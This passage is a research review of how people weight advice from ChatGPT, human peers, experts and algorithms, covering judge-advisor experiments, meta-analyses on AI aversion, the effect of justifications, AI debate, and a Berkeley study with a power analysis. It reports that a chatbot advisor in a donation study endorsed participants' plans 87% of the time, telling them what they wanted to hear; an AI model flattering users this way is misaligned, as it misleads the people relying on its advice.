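Fu and Hanaki compared advice from real advisors, either ChatGPT running on GPT-4 or another student in the same session. Their participants, students at Osaka University, read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a human had written. Humans wrote ten of the articles, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote another ten, and the last ten began with human text and continued with GPT-2's. After seeing the advisor's answer, the students could revise their own, and their pay depended on accuracy.

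In sessions in 2023 and 2024, students gave ChatGPT's advice a mean weight of 0.59 and other students' advice 0.33. Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions in 2025 with new students, who got advice from linguists, ChatGPT, or students who had taken part earlier. In the table, accuracy is 100 minus the average error in percentage points. Answering 50% every time would have scored 60.3.

| Advisor | Years | Judges | Accuracy of advice | Weight on advice |
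|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 45 | 72.1 | 0.59 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–24 | 42 | 71.9 | 0.33 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 44 | 69.2 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 42 | 72.2 | 0.51 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 47 | 71.6 | 0.32 |

ChatGPT's advice was hardly more accurate than the students', so accuracy can't justify giving it nearly twice the weight. The judges' own first answers were about as accurate as the advice (70.3 and 71.3 in the first two groups), so the best weight for both advisors was probably near 0.5. By that standard, judges gave ChatGPT slightly too much weight and their fellow students considerably too little. The group with ChatGPT improved more, by 3.1 points against 1.4.

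Judges gave almost the same weight to advice from students in earlier sessions as to advice from students in the same room, so sitting in the room with the advisors doesn't explain the low weight.

The linguists' advice was, if anything, less accurate than the students', perhaps because Fu and Hanaki paid only the students for accuracy. The judges did not know this and trusted the linguists' title, giving their advice much more weight than the students' and, in the 2025 sessions, slightly more than ChatGPT's. This again suggests that judges compare how competent they think advisors are, and that they rank a chatbot closer to a specialist than to a classmate.

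The weight people gave ChatGPT's advice fell from 0.59 to 0.51 between the two sets of sessions. Fu and Hanaki suggest that people's beliefs about AI detection had changed. But they had also moved a questionnaire about AI from the end of the session to the beginning, and with only 42 to 45 students in each group, the students may have differed. Comparing ChatGPT with linguists within the 2025 sessions is fairer, although the difference of 0.05 is small.

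Because the advice differed between groups, the gap between ChatGPT and the students isn't purely an effect of the label. The averages were almost equal, but the individual answers may have followed different patterns, and some may have been further from the judges' own. In addition, Fu and Hanaki had asked ChatGPT how "real" each news story was, rather than what share of it a human had written. But the judges saw only a number on a slider, so ChatGPT's writing could not have influenced them.

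### Advice in conversation

Outside the laboratory, people who ask a chatbot for advice usually get paragraphs, and they can reply. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared live conversations with an AI and with a person. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and some decided without a chat. After exclusions, the study had 572 people, including those who gave the advice.

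Participants who had talked to the AI rated their advisor as more rational and trustworthy, and the advice as more convincing and of higher quality, than participants who had talked to a person did. All four differences were at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

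The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisors wrote 65. The AI gave more facts about the charity and was more likely to explain its recommendation. It also endorsed what the participant was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans, and participants noticed that it told them what they wanted to hear. The high ratings may therefore be a response to effort and flattery rather than to the advisor being an AI. The human advisors were strangers doing a short paid task, and a friend would probably have written more.

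The similar donations make sense given that the AI and human advisors recommended similar amounts. When they suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from the humans. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation its suggestions moved towards what the participant wanted.

Participants also had firm views of their own. The amount they named before the conversation accounted for about two thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. An advisor can help less with this decision than with a question about dates or distances, because nobody can be wrong about how much they want to give away.

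The advice may still have had an effect. The results are compatible with the AI having lowered the average donation by about £10, or raised it by about £1, compared with no advice. An average can also stay the same when some people give more after a conversation and others give less. Maier and colleagues could have calculated a weight on advice only for conversations in which the advisor named an amount, about a third of those with humans and two thirds of those with the AI.

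Maier and colleagues told participants truthfully whether their advisor was a human or an AI. Everyone with an AI advisor believed this, but only 64% of those with a human advisor did. The main results were the same when the analysis left out the doubters. But people now have good reason to suspect that a stranger's text comes from a chatbot, so researchers who compare the two labels will have to check what participants believed.

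A 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus* by Boissin, Costello and colleagues, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, comes closer to testing the effect of the label in a conversation. An AI model argued with people about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and others to a human expert. The conversations lowered confidence in the belief in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so the content of the conversations seems to have persuaded people.

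The conspiracy and donation results may also differ because the AI in the conspiracy study had instructions to argue against what the participant believed, while the AI in the donation study mostly supported what the participant already planned to do. Maier and colleagues cite other experiments on behaviour with mixed results. In one, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether a human or an AI had written it. In another, which used economic games, people preferred human advice and acted more generously after it than after an AI's.

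### What the largest reviews find

Several recent meta-analyses have combined hundreds of comparisons between humans and AI. They cover much more than advice, including robots that serve coffee and software that screens job applicants, and most of the outcomes are opinions or intentions rather than the weight people gave to advice. They report results in standard deviations, usually written *d*. Positive values mean people preferred the AI, and values around 0.2 are usually considered small.

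*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the answer needs to be tailored to an individual. People preferred AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, people preferred AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and dating a painting, which is one of Vodrahalli's four tasks.

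The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives results for each combination. These figures leave out eight outliers. The last column shows the range in which the true effect of a new study should fall 80% of the time.

| AI more capable than humans? | Tailored answer needed? | Average preference for AI (*d*) | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
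| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Most judge-advisor tasks belong in the first row, because distances and dates are the same for everyone and computers seem good at estimating them. This would explain why appreciation is common in judge-advisor experiments although people prefer humans in most other settings. But even in the first row, a new study could easily find a slight preference for humans.

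Coders, not participants, assigned these categories by rating how capable people think AI is in each context and how much the context calls for a personal answer. The researchers also sorted the tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, but neither predicted when people would prefer AI, so the popular idea that people accept machines for logic and refuse them for feelings is too simple.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). Their detailed results, published online as *Descriptive Statistics*, support Hou and Jung's explanation. People preferred a human expert to AI (*d* = −0.27) but had no preference between AI and a human non-expert (*d* = 0.01). About four fifths of the comparisons used an expert, so the overall average mostly reflects preferences between AI and experts.

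Aversion also depended on how much autonomy the AI had. It was clear when the AI acted largely on its own (*d* = −0.28), but close to zero and not significant when the AI's autonomy was limited (*d* = −0.05). An AI advisor is nearer to the second case, because the judge makes the final decision.

Aversion has also declined, with an average of −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in later ones. Part of this decline may reflect a change in what researchers studied rather than in what people think. The studies end in 2023, so they provide little evidence about people who use chatbots every day.

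Whether a task was subjective or objective made less difference than many researchers expected. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues in which people were more averse to algorithms for subjective tasks than for objective ones. Across the 440 effects, the estimate was also more negative for subjective tasks (−0.26) than for objective ones (−0.19), but the difference was small and not significant.

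### Liking an advisor and using its advice

The meta-analyses disagree about whether people act on their preferences. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 effects from 327 studies of customers' responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers tended to view automated agents less favourably than human ones, but they chose, followed and bought from automated agents about as much as human ones. By this account, surveys exaggerate how much people resist AI.

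The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people who only evaluated advice rated AI and human advice about equally, but people who had to decide whether to follow it preferred the human's. For example, people rated a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a person, but were more likely to adopt the person's. The preference was weaker when the decision mattered less to them personally.

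The other two meta-analyses leave the question open. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports stronger appreciation for attitudes than for behaviour, which agrees with the second result. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly less aversion for behaviour (−0.14) than for other outcomes (−0.23), which agrees with the first, but the difference was not significant, and only 67 of their 440 effects were for behaviour.

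Some of the conflict probably arises because studies count different things as behaviour. Buying from a chatbot in an online shop and accepting a treatment plan both count, but the shopper may care only about the product. Both are also usually all-or-nothing choices, so they don't show partial shifts towards the advice, as weight on advice does.

A rating also describes only the advisor, whereas the weight compares the advisor with the judge. Wang and Du's experiments showed a similar gap between trust and weight. In the donation study, participants could find the AI more trustworthy than a stranger and still give the amount they had planned.

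## How reasons given with advice change the weight

The advisors in Maier and colleagues' donation study could explain their recommendations, but in most judge-advisor experiments the judge gets only an answer. A justification, meaning the reasons an advisor gives with the advice, may help the judge tell good advice from bad, or it may just make the advice more persuasive.

### General and selective effects

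A justification has a general effect if it makes the judge give more weight to all of the advisor's advice, right or wrong. It has a selective effect if it raises the weight on correct advice and lowers the weight on wrong advice.

Suppose a judge and an advisor disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. One of them must be right each time, and each is right on 50. The judge either keeps their own answer or adopts the advisor's.

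| Justification | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Average weight | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
| With a selective effect | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.4 | 70 |
| With a general effect | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.6 | 50 |

The selective justification raised accuracy by 20 points, while the general one did not change it. A researcher who measured only the average weight would miss this and conclude that the general justification had worked and the selective one had done nothing.

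If *p* is the share of disagreements in which the advisor is right, *c* the share of right advice that the judge adopts and *e* the share of wrong advice that the judge adopts, then

final accuracy = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*)

A general effect raises *c* and *e* together, so it improves accuracy only when the advisor is right in more than half of the disagreements. If the advisor is right in 70% of them, increasing the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 raises accuracy from 46% to 54%. If the advisor is right in 30%, the same increase lowers accuracy from 54% to 46%.

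For numerical estimates, a general effect is more often useful, because averaging helps even when nobody knows whose estimate is better. But when the advisor is as able as the judge, raising the weight on advice from the pooled average of 0.39 to 0.5 adds only the last 5% of the improvement possible from averaging. A selective effect could improve accuracy more. If two people make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20, averaging gives a typical error of 14.1, while a judge who could always tell which estimate was closer would have a typical error of 12.1. No real justification is that informative, but good reasons can make a judge more accurate than averaging would.

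### What unequal access to reasons predicts

Yaniv argues that judges discount advice because they don't know the advisor's reasons. If so, showing them those reasons should make them discount it less. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) make this prediction in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* and trace it to support theory, which holds that people find an event more probable when it is described in more detail.

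The prediction that reasons will raise the average weight also assumes that judges who see only a number underestimate the advisor's reasons, for example by assuming that an advisor who gave no reasons had none. But a judge can instead suppose that the advisor had reasons of ordinary quality. Seeing good reasons should then raise the weight and seeing poor ones should lower it, so the average should stay about the same. An unchanged average would therefore count against Yaniv's explanation, but it would not show that judges had ignored the reasons.

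A rise in weight would not settle the matter either, because the evolutionary explanation, that people are wary of being misled, predicts it too. A judge can check an argument without trusting the person who made it, and in a 2011 online discussion of Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier described argument as the remedy for this wariness.

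Reasons probably won't eliminate discounting, though, since the people in Trouche and colleagues' life-expectancy experiments favoured answers they had never had any reasons for.

### Written reasons for an estimate

In a master's thesis, *Reducing egocentric advice discounting*, Georgiev (2020) ran the most direct test. The 118 participants estimated the dates of ten historical events, saw an anonymous advisor's date for each and could then revise their own. Of these, 58 also saw a short explanation of how the advisor had arrived at each date. The advice came from ten volunteers, a different one for each event, who had supplied their dates and explanations beforehand.

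Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.35 with the explanation and 0.36 without it. (The thesis swaps the two groups in its text, but its table and correlations agree on this order.) Given how much participants varied, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.08 to a rise of about 0.06. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit, but it would very probably have detected an end to discounting, which would have raised the weight by about 0.14, to 0.50.

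Georgiev's result is weak evidence against reasons in general, because the reasons in the study may not have been good. When amateurs explain how they dated an event, it is often clear that they were guessing. Participants might have given more weight to advice with a sound explanation and less to advice with a poor one, and the average would not show it. They also had little incentive to be accurate, because one of them would win €10 regardless of accuracy.

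In the fourth study of *Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011), 122 people from a university's pool of paid participants estimated what percentage of the pool held various political views, such as support for same-sex marriage. Each person saw a partner's estimates. Some pairs then wrote three reasons for their own estimates and swapped them. Others swapped three written questions about the partner's estimates, but nobody answered them before the next round of estimates.

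Exchanging reasons had slightly less effect than exchanging unanswered questions, which contained no information about the answer. People who had exchanged reasons moved 34.3% of the way towards their partner's estimate, and people who had exchanged questions moved 36.2%. The reasons group moved at least halfway on 32% of estimates and the questions group on 36%, a difference that was just statistically significant.

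The people in the reasons group had also written reasons of their own, which may have made them surer of themselves. Minson and colleagues expected this because they think people tend to see their own view as objective and blame disagreement on the other person's bias, and that asking a question makes this harder to assume. But the design can't separate the effect of receiving reasons from the effect of giving them. There was also no group that exchanged only numbers, so the reasons may have raised the weight somewhat, but less than the questions did.

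The reasons didn't clearly make people more selective either. Across both groups, people were no more likely to move at least halfway toward their partner's estimate when it was the better one. Those who had asked questions chose somewhat better than those who had given reasons, and their final estimates were more accurate. This is odd, since they had less information, and it needs replication before anyone bases advice on it.

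The same reason can also count for more or less depending on who gives it. Tzioti, Wierenga and van Osselaer (2014), in *The Effect of Intuitive Advice Justification on Advice Taking*, compared advice justified by intuition with advice justified by analysis. People usually doubted advice based on intuition, but they used it more when it came from a senior advisor. For products that people buy for the experience, intuition could be more persuasive than analysis. This makes some sense, because a senior person's intuition may draw on years of cases, and it is hard to calculate whether someone will enjoy an experience such as a holiday.

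Closeness to the advisor is harder to defend as a reason to follow poorly justified advice. *How Do Auditors Weight Informal Contrary Advice?* reports that non-specialist auditors gave advice from a more distant colleague more weight when it was easier to justify. They gave advice from a close colleague a lot of weight however well it could be justified.

### What discussion adds

Talking lets two people question each other's reasons, which written advice alone doesn't allow. Minson and colleagues examined this in their first study. Sixty-six Israeli business students, in pairs, estimated nine statistics, such as how much an average family of four spends on food each month. Each student gave estimates, saw their partner's estimates and confidence, and revised. Each pair then had to agree on a joint estimate, half of them by talking and half by passing written numbers back and forth until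 they settled on one. Finally, each student gave an individual estimate again.

After seeing the partner's numbers, students moved 30.4% of the way towards them, and their typical error fell from a factor of about 2.4 to about 2.1. Their revised estimates were roughly as accurate as the average of the two original estimates. The joint estimates were even more accurate, and the pairs who had talked improved more than those who had exchanged numbers.

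This advantage seems to come from cases where both first estimates were too high or both were too low. Averaging can't beat the average person in such cases, so a pair can improve only by working out whose estimate is better. Talking reduced the typical error factor in these cases by about 9%, while exchanging numbers reduced it by only about 1%. When the two estimates bracketed the truth, both methods seemed to help. Discussion therefore helped pairs select the better estimate in a way that exchanging numbers didn't. Only the students who had talked kept this benefit when they answered alone again.

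A pair that has to agree isn't a judge-advisor system, although the last round is close to one. Discussion also involves more than reasons, since the students could hear hesitation in a partner's voice or notice who gave way first.

Discussion helps much less when both people have the same bias. In another of the studies, 18 pairs of competitive ballroom dancers watched a video of their own performance and estimated how expert judges would score it. They expected 50.6 points out of 100 on average, and after discussing it, the couples expected 51.4. The judges gave 29.5. The partners probably had much the same reasons for their estimates.

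Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2017), in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, found that discussion could do as well as averaging if people had first made independent estimates and the answer had a natural range. Without those initial estimates, discussion made people less accurate because they considered too narrow a range of answers. Asking for an initial estimate can make people discount advice more, but here it preserved a second opinion that discussion would otherwise have lost.

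### Arguments that a judge can check

Reasons have a much larger effect on problems with a provable answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 students in Paris this problem and two similar ones. After answering, each student read another participant's argument for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. The researchers matched the arguments roughly in length and gave no sign of how confident the writers had been.

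They then ran several online versions with a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at Patrick, who isn't married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say it depends on Linda. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

| Experiment | Wrong answers changed after an argument for the right one | Right answers changed after an argument for the wrong one |
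|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and similar problems | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Married puzzle, one argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Married puzzle, randomly chosen arguments | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |
| Married puzzle, arguments for both answers | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |

In the formula, *c* was between 0.39 and 0.49 and *e* was zero, so the justification was as selective as it could be. Participants seem to have followed the argument's logic, not just its tone. When Trouche and colleagues reworded the puzzle so that "it depends" became the right answer, the argument that had worked before persuaded only one of 26 people.

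The judge's confidence made little difference. Among people who got the married puzzle wrong, 42% of the more confident changed their answer, compared with 36% of the less confident. With estimates, confident judges usually take less advice, so they may be more open to a proof than to a numerical estimate.

The advisor's confidence also mattered less than usual. In a third experiment, students in Switzerland solved the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Of the 22 groups analysed, 11 had at least one member with the right answer, and all 11 adopted it, even though the most confident member had been wrong in four of them. Correct answers rose from 22% alone to 63% in groups. When the students worked alone again afterwards, 39% solved two new puzzles of the same type. The answer to one of these was "it depends", which means many students had learned the method and weren't just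 repeating "yes".

However, the experiments with printed arguments had no group that saw only the other person's answer. Someone who reads "5 cents" might check it and find that it works, without an argument. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier made this comparison for large groups in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. The right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

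The zeros in the last column also need careful interpretation, because on the married puzzle the researchers counted people as right only if they could explain why. The advisors who were wrong gave these people the obvious answer, which they had probably already considered and rejected. Someone who had guessed correctly would have been easier to mislead.

Judges can be this selective only if they can test the argument on their own. Nobody can test a reason for dating a canal to 1830 that way, which may explain why reasons had a large effect with these puzzles but little effect with Georgiev's dates.

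### Explanations from algorithms

Before language models became common, researchers hoped that people would use an algorithm more wisely if they could see how it worked, but the results were disappointing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to predict New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Only some of them could see how the model calculated its predictions. They did not follow the model more closely than the others did, and they were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

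In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped them, but adding explanations didn't help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Pálfi and colleagues tested the effect of a different kind of information, facts about the advisor's data and accuracy. In their study, 157 general practitioners in the UK read descriptions of 20 imaginary patients and estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have colorectal cancer. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator available in British practices, and could revise their own. About half of the doctors had first read that the calculator was based on the records of 2.5 million patients and that it distinguished patients with cancer from those without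 it about 90% of the time.

The doctors gave the calculator an average weight of 0.54, which is high for this field. On average, their first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points and their final estimates by 6.4. They kept their own estimate in 29% of cases, adopted the calculator's in 27%, and chose a final estimate near the middle of the two in only 12%.

They also took conflicting advice seriously. The further the calculator's estimate was from a doctor's, the more the doctors revised their own. Each extra point of distance added about 0.78 points of revision when the two estimates were close and about 0.58 when they were 50 points apart. Schultze and colleagues found a similar pattern for estimates of distances and calories, but here the advice was real and the question far more serious.

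The information about the calculator made no detectable difference. Doctors who read it moved 0.4 points further, with a margin of error from 1.2 points less to 1.9 points more. In an analysis that did not account for the distance of the advice, the difference was 1.4 points and close to significant, so a small effect remains possible. Most of the doctors already had a good opinion of such calculators, and they may have learned nothing new from the description. Participants in Kovach and colleagues' study reacted the same way to accuracy figures for their AI.

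The doctors learned how the calculator worked in general, but not why it gave one patient 4% and another 40%, so the study didn't test reasons for particular advice. A general description can't have a selective effect, because it is the same for every estimate. A list of the symptoms behind each estimate might help a doctor see when the calculator had missed something.

Pálfi and colleagues argue that the best weight here was close to 1, so even 0.54 was too low. This is plausible for their imaginary patients, whose descriptions contained only the facts QCancer uses. A doctor with a real patient can see and ask about things the calculator doesn't include, and should then give some weight to their own judgment.

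### Length, sources and contradictions

Language models explain nearly all their answers, including the wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers when they read the usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when it was no more accurate. People judged the answers' accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

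In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

These features differ in whether they are evidence that an answer is right. A feature is evidence if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its explanation is free of contradictions for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an explanation without contradictions should raise the judge's confidence in the answer only from 70% to 78%, while one with a contradiction should lower it to 37%. Finding a contradiction is more informative than not finding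 one. If explanations of right and wrong answers are equally long, length should not affect the judge's confidence.

The length of an advisor's explanation may once have been a reasonable cue to its quality, because writing 500 words takes effort and is hard for a person who knows little about the subject. A language model can easily write that much about a subject it knows little about, so a judge who trusts its longer explanations as they would a person's will give its mistakes too much weight. Fluent prose is a poor cue for the same reason.

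Steps that a judge can check are the best evidence, as the bat-and-ball problem shows, but only if the judge checks them. A source that supports the answer is also good evidence, though weaker. A citation that nobody opens shows only that the advisor found something to cite, which people can usually do for false claims as well as true ones.

### Two advisors who argue opposite sides

A judge who can't check an argument could hear from someone motivated to find its faults. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as that homemade masks block less than surgical ones.

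After giving a first answer, the judge either read a debate between two AI advisors, one on each side, or talked to a single AI advisor. The researchers assigned the single advisor a side to argue, which was correct half of the time. Both formats lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. All the advisors ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and had reference sources to cite.

The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 sessions with one advisor. The final difference of 10 points came mainly from judges with mainstream views, who were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one advisor. Among sceptical judges, the difference was about 5 points and not significant.

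The sessions with one advisor show how selective its arguments were.

| What the single advisor argued for | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answer, which was right | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| The judge's own answer, which was wrong | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |
| The right answer, against the judge | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| The wrong answer, against the judge | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |

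When the advisor disagreed with them, judges adopted right advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 51% of the time. The arguments helped judges tell right advice from wrong, but much less than the arguments about the puzzles did. About half of the judges who had been right gave up their answer when a well-sourced advisor was wrong. Because the advisor was wrong in 63% of the disagreements, judges became less accurate overall, even though they were more likely to adopt right advice than wrong advice.

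Hearing opposing arguments helped judges mainly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 23% of the sessions with one advisor, compared with 9% of the debates. Judges corrected their wrong answers about equally often in both formats. Similarly, on Trouche and colleagues' puzzle, people who read the arguments for both answers were as likely to find the right one as people who read only the argument for it.

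Debate also improved the judges' calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one advisor. Always stating 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after hearing one advisor.

But the single advisor in this comparison was unusually bad. Researchers made it argue for a false claim half of the time, whereas a chatbot that tries to answer correctly would do so less often. Based on the table, about 84% of the judges' final answers would have been right if the advisor had always argued for the truth, and about 38% if it had always argued against it. An advisor that was right 70% of the time would therefore have roughly matched the debates, if judges reacted to its arguments in the same way.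 Debate seems most useful when the judge has no idea whether a single advisor would be that reliable, or has reason to think that it might be arguing for a side.

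## An experiment that varied both the advisor's label and the justification

Most researchers vary either the advisor's label or the presence of reasons. Zhang varied both in one experiment in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results could show whether reasons have a different effect when they seem to come from a machine.

### The task

The 118 participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, mostly business majors in their third or fourth year. They answered questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects that AI developers use to compare language models. Zhang kept 25 subjects in which college students had a reasonable chance of answering correctly, such as US history, nutrition and formal logic, and drew 688 questions from them. Each student answered at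 least 20 questions and could then stop or continue. The students gave 2,828 answers in total, about 24 each.

Students gave probabilities for the four options before and after seeing the advisor's recommendation, then learned the right answer before the next question. The experiment randomly assigned each student an advisor labeled either an "AI chatbot" or an "expert", with or without a written justification.

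All the advice really came from text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI that was similar in ability to the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Zhang had it reason step by step before it answered, and used this reasoning as the justification. Having it answer first and explain afterwards gave the same accuracy but more awkward explanations. The advice was right 63.9% of the time.

Students in the "expert" group therefore read an AI's reasoning under a label that suggested a person. At least one of them believed the label and wrote in to say they had pictured a different expert for each question, perhaps professors from different Berkeley departments.

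### Paying students for honest probabilities

Students earned points according to the Brier score. For a question with four options, the formula is

Brier score = sum over the four options of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A student who puts 100% on the right option scores 0, the best possible result, and one who puts 100% on a wrong option scores 2. Putting 25% on each option always gives 0.75. (These numbers aren't comparable with the Brier scores in the debate experiment on COVID-19 claims, where the scale ran from 0 to 1.)

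Each answer earned 750 points minus 1,000 times its Brier score. A student who put 100% on one option therefore earned 750 points if it was right and lost 1,250 if it was wrong, while a student who put 25% on each option earned nothing. First and final answers counted equally, which gave students a reason to think before they saw the advice.

This rule is appealing because exaggerating confidence lowers a student's average score. Suppose a student thinks one option is 70% likely and each of the others 10%. Reporting these probabilities earns 630 points if the favoured option is right and loses 570 if it isn't, for an average of 270. Claiming 100% earns 750 or loses 1,250, for an average of 150.

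The prizes partly undid this. The five highest scorers won $10 each, and students also got tickets for a $50 draw in proportion to their points. Someone trying to finish in the top five may do better by gambling on 100% than by maximising their average, and Zhang concedes that this could have encouraged overconfidence.

### The preregistered results

Zhang had predicted, and registered in advance, that students would give more weight to advice from the "AI chatbot". The regression allows for differences between students and between questions. Its estimates imply these average weights:

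| Label | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 0.33 (24 students) | 0.39 (32 students) |
| Expert | 0.30 (28 students) | 0.33 (34 students) |

The differences are in the predicted direction, but none is statistically significant. Each interval below is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
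| "Expert" instead of "AI chatbot", without reasons | −0.027 | 0.059 | −0.14 to 0.09 |
| Reasons instead of none, from an "AI chatbot" | 0.057 | 0.058 | −0.06 to 0.17 |
| Change in the effect of reasons under the "expert" label | −0.027 | 0.079 | −0.18 to 0.13 |

Because the regression includes an interaction (the third row), the first row gives the estimated effect of the "expert" label only for students who saw no reasons, and the second gives the estimated effect of reasons only for students with a chatbot. Among students who saw reasons, the estimated effect of the "expert" label is −0.027 − 0.027, or about −0.05. Under the "expert" label, the estimated effect of reasons is 0.057 − 0.027, or 0.03.

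Averaging over the other factor gives a more useful estimate of each effect, and a more precise one because it uses all 118 students. The "expert" label lowers the weight by about 0.04 (interval −0.12 to 0.04), and reasons raise it by about 0.04 (interval −0.03 to 0.12). The label could therefore lower the weight by around 0.1, as Zhang expected, and reasons could raise it by a similar amount. An effect that size would be about a third of the average weight, so the nonsignificant results don't show that the effects are small.

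The averaged interval excludes a gap as large as the 0.15 that Logg and colleagues found between an algorithm and a group of ordinary people. But those people weren't experts, so the two results don't conflict.

Feedback may also have weakened the label's effect, since a title matters less once the judge has seen the advisor's track record. After ten questions, a student had learned whether each of ten recommendations was right, and the regression averages over the whole session.

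### Could the experiment have found an effect?

Zhang reports that the sample was large enough to detect a difference of 0.336 standard deviations between two groups, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% threshold. This is too optimistic. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest difference that a study can detect with these odds is about

*d* = 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

With 56 students assigned a chatbot advisor and 62 assigned an expert, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 0.52 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.336 standard deviations would have taken about 140 students in each group. Judging by the standard errors, students' average weights had a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference in weight of about 0.11 or more.

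The 2,828 answers do little to change this. Having more answers from the same student helps measure how that student treats advice, but each student saw only one label, so the comparison between labels depends on the number of students.

The actual difference between the labels was 0.195 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of this size would take 412 participants in each group, or about 824 in total, which is seven times as many students as took part. Zhang treats 412 as the total and so describes the required sample as about four times larger. Detecting the effect found for the justification would take about 870 participants in total. If the true effect of the label were the size the experiment found, a study with 118 students would miss it more than four times out of five.

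The test of the interaction was even weaker. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the effect of reasons differed between the two labels by at least about 0.22, which is two thirds of the average weight. It therefore provides little evidence on its most distinctive question, whether reasons matter more when they come from a chatbot or from an expert.

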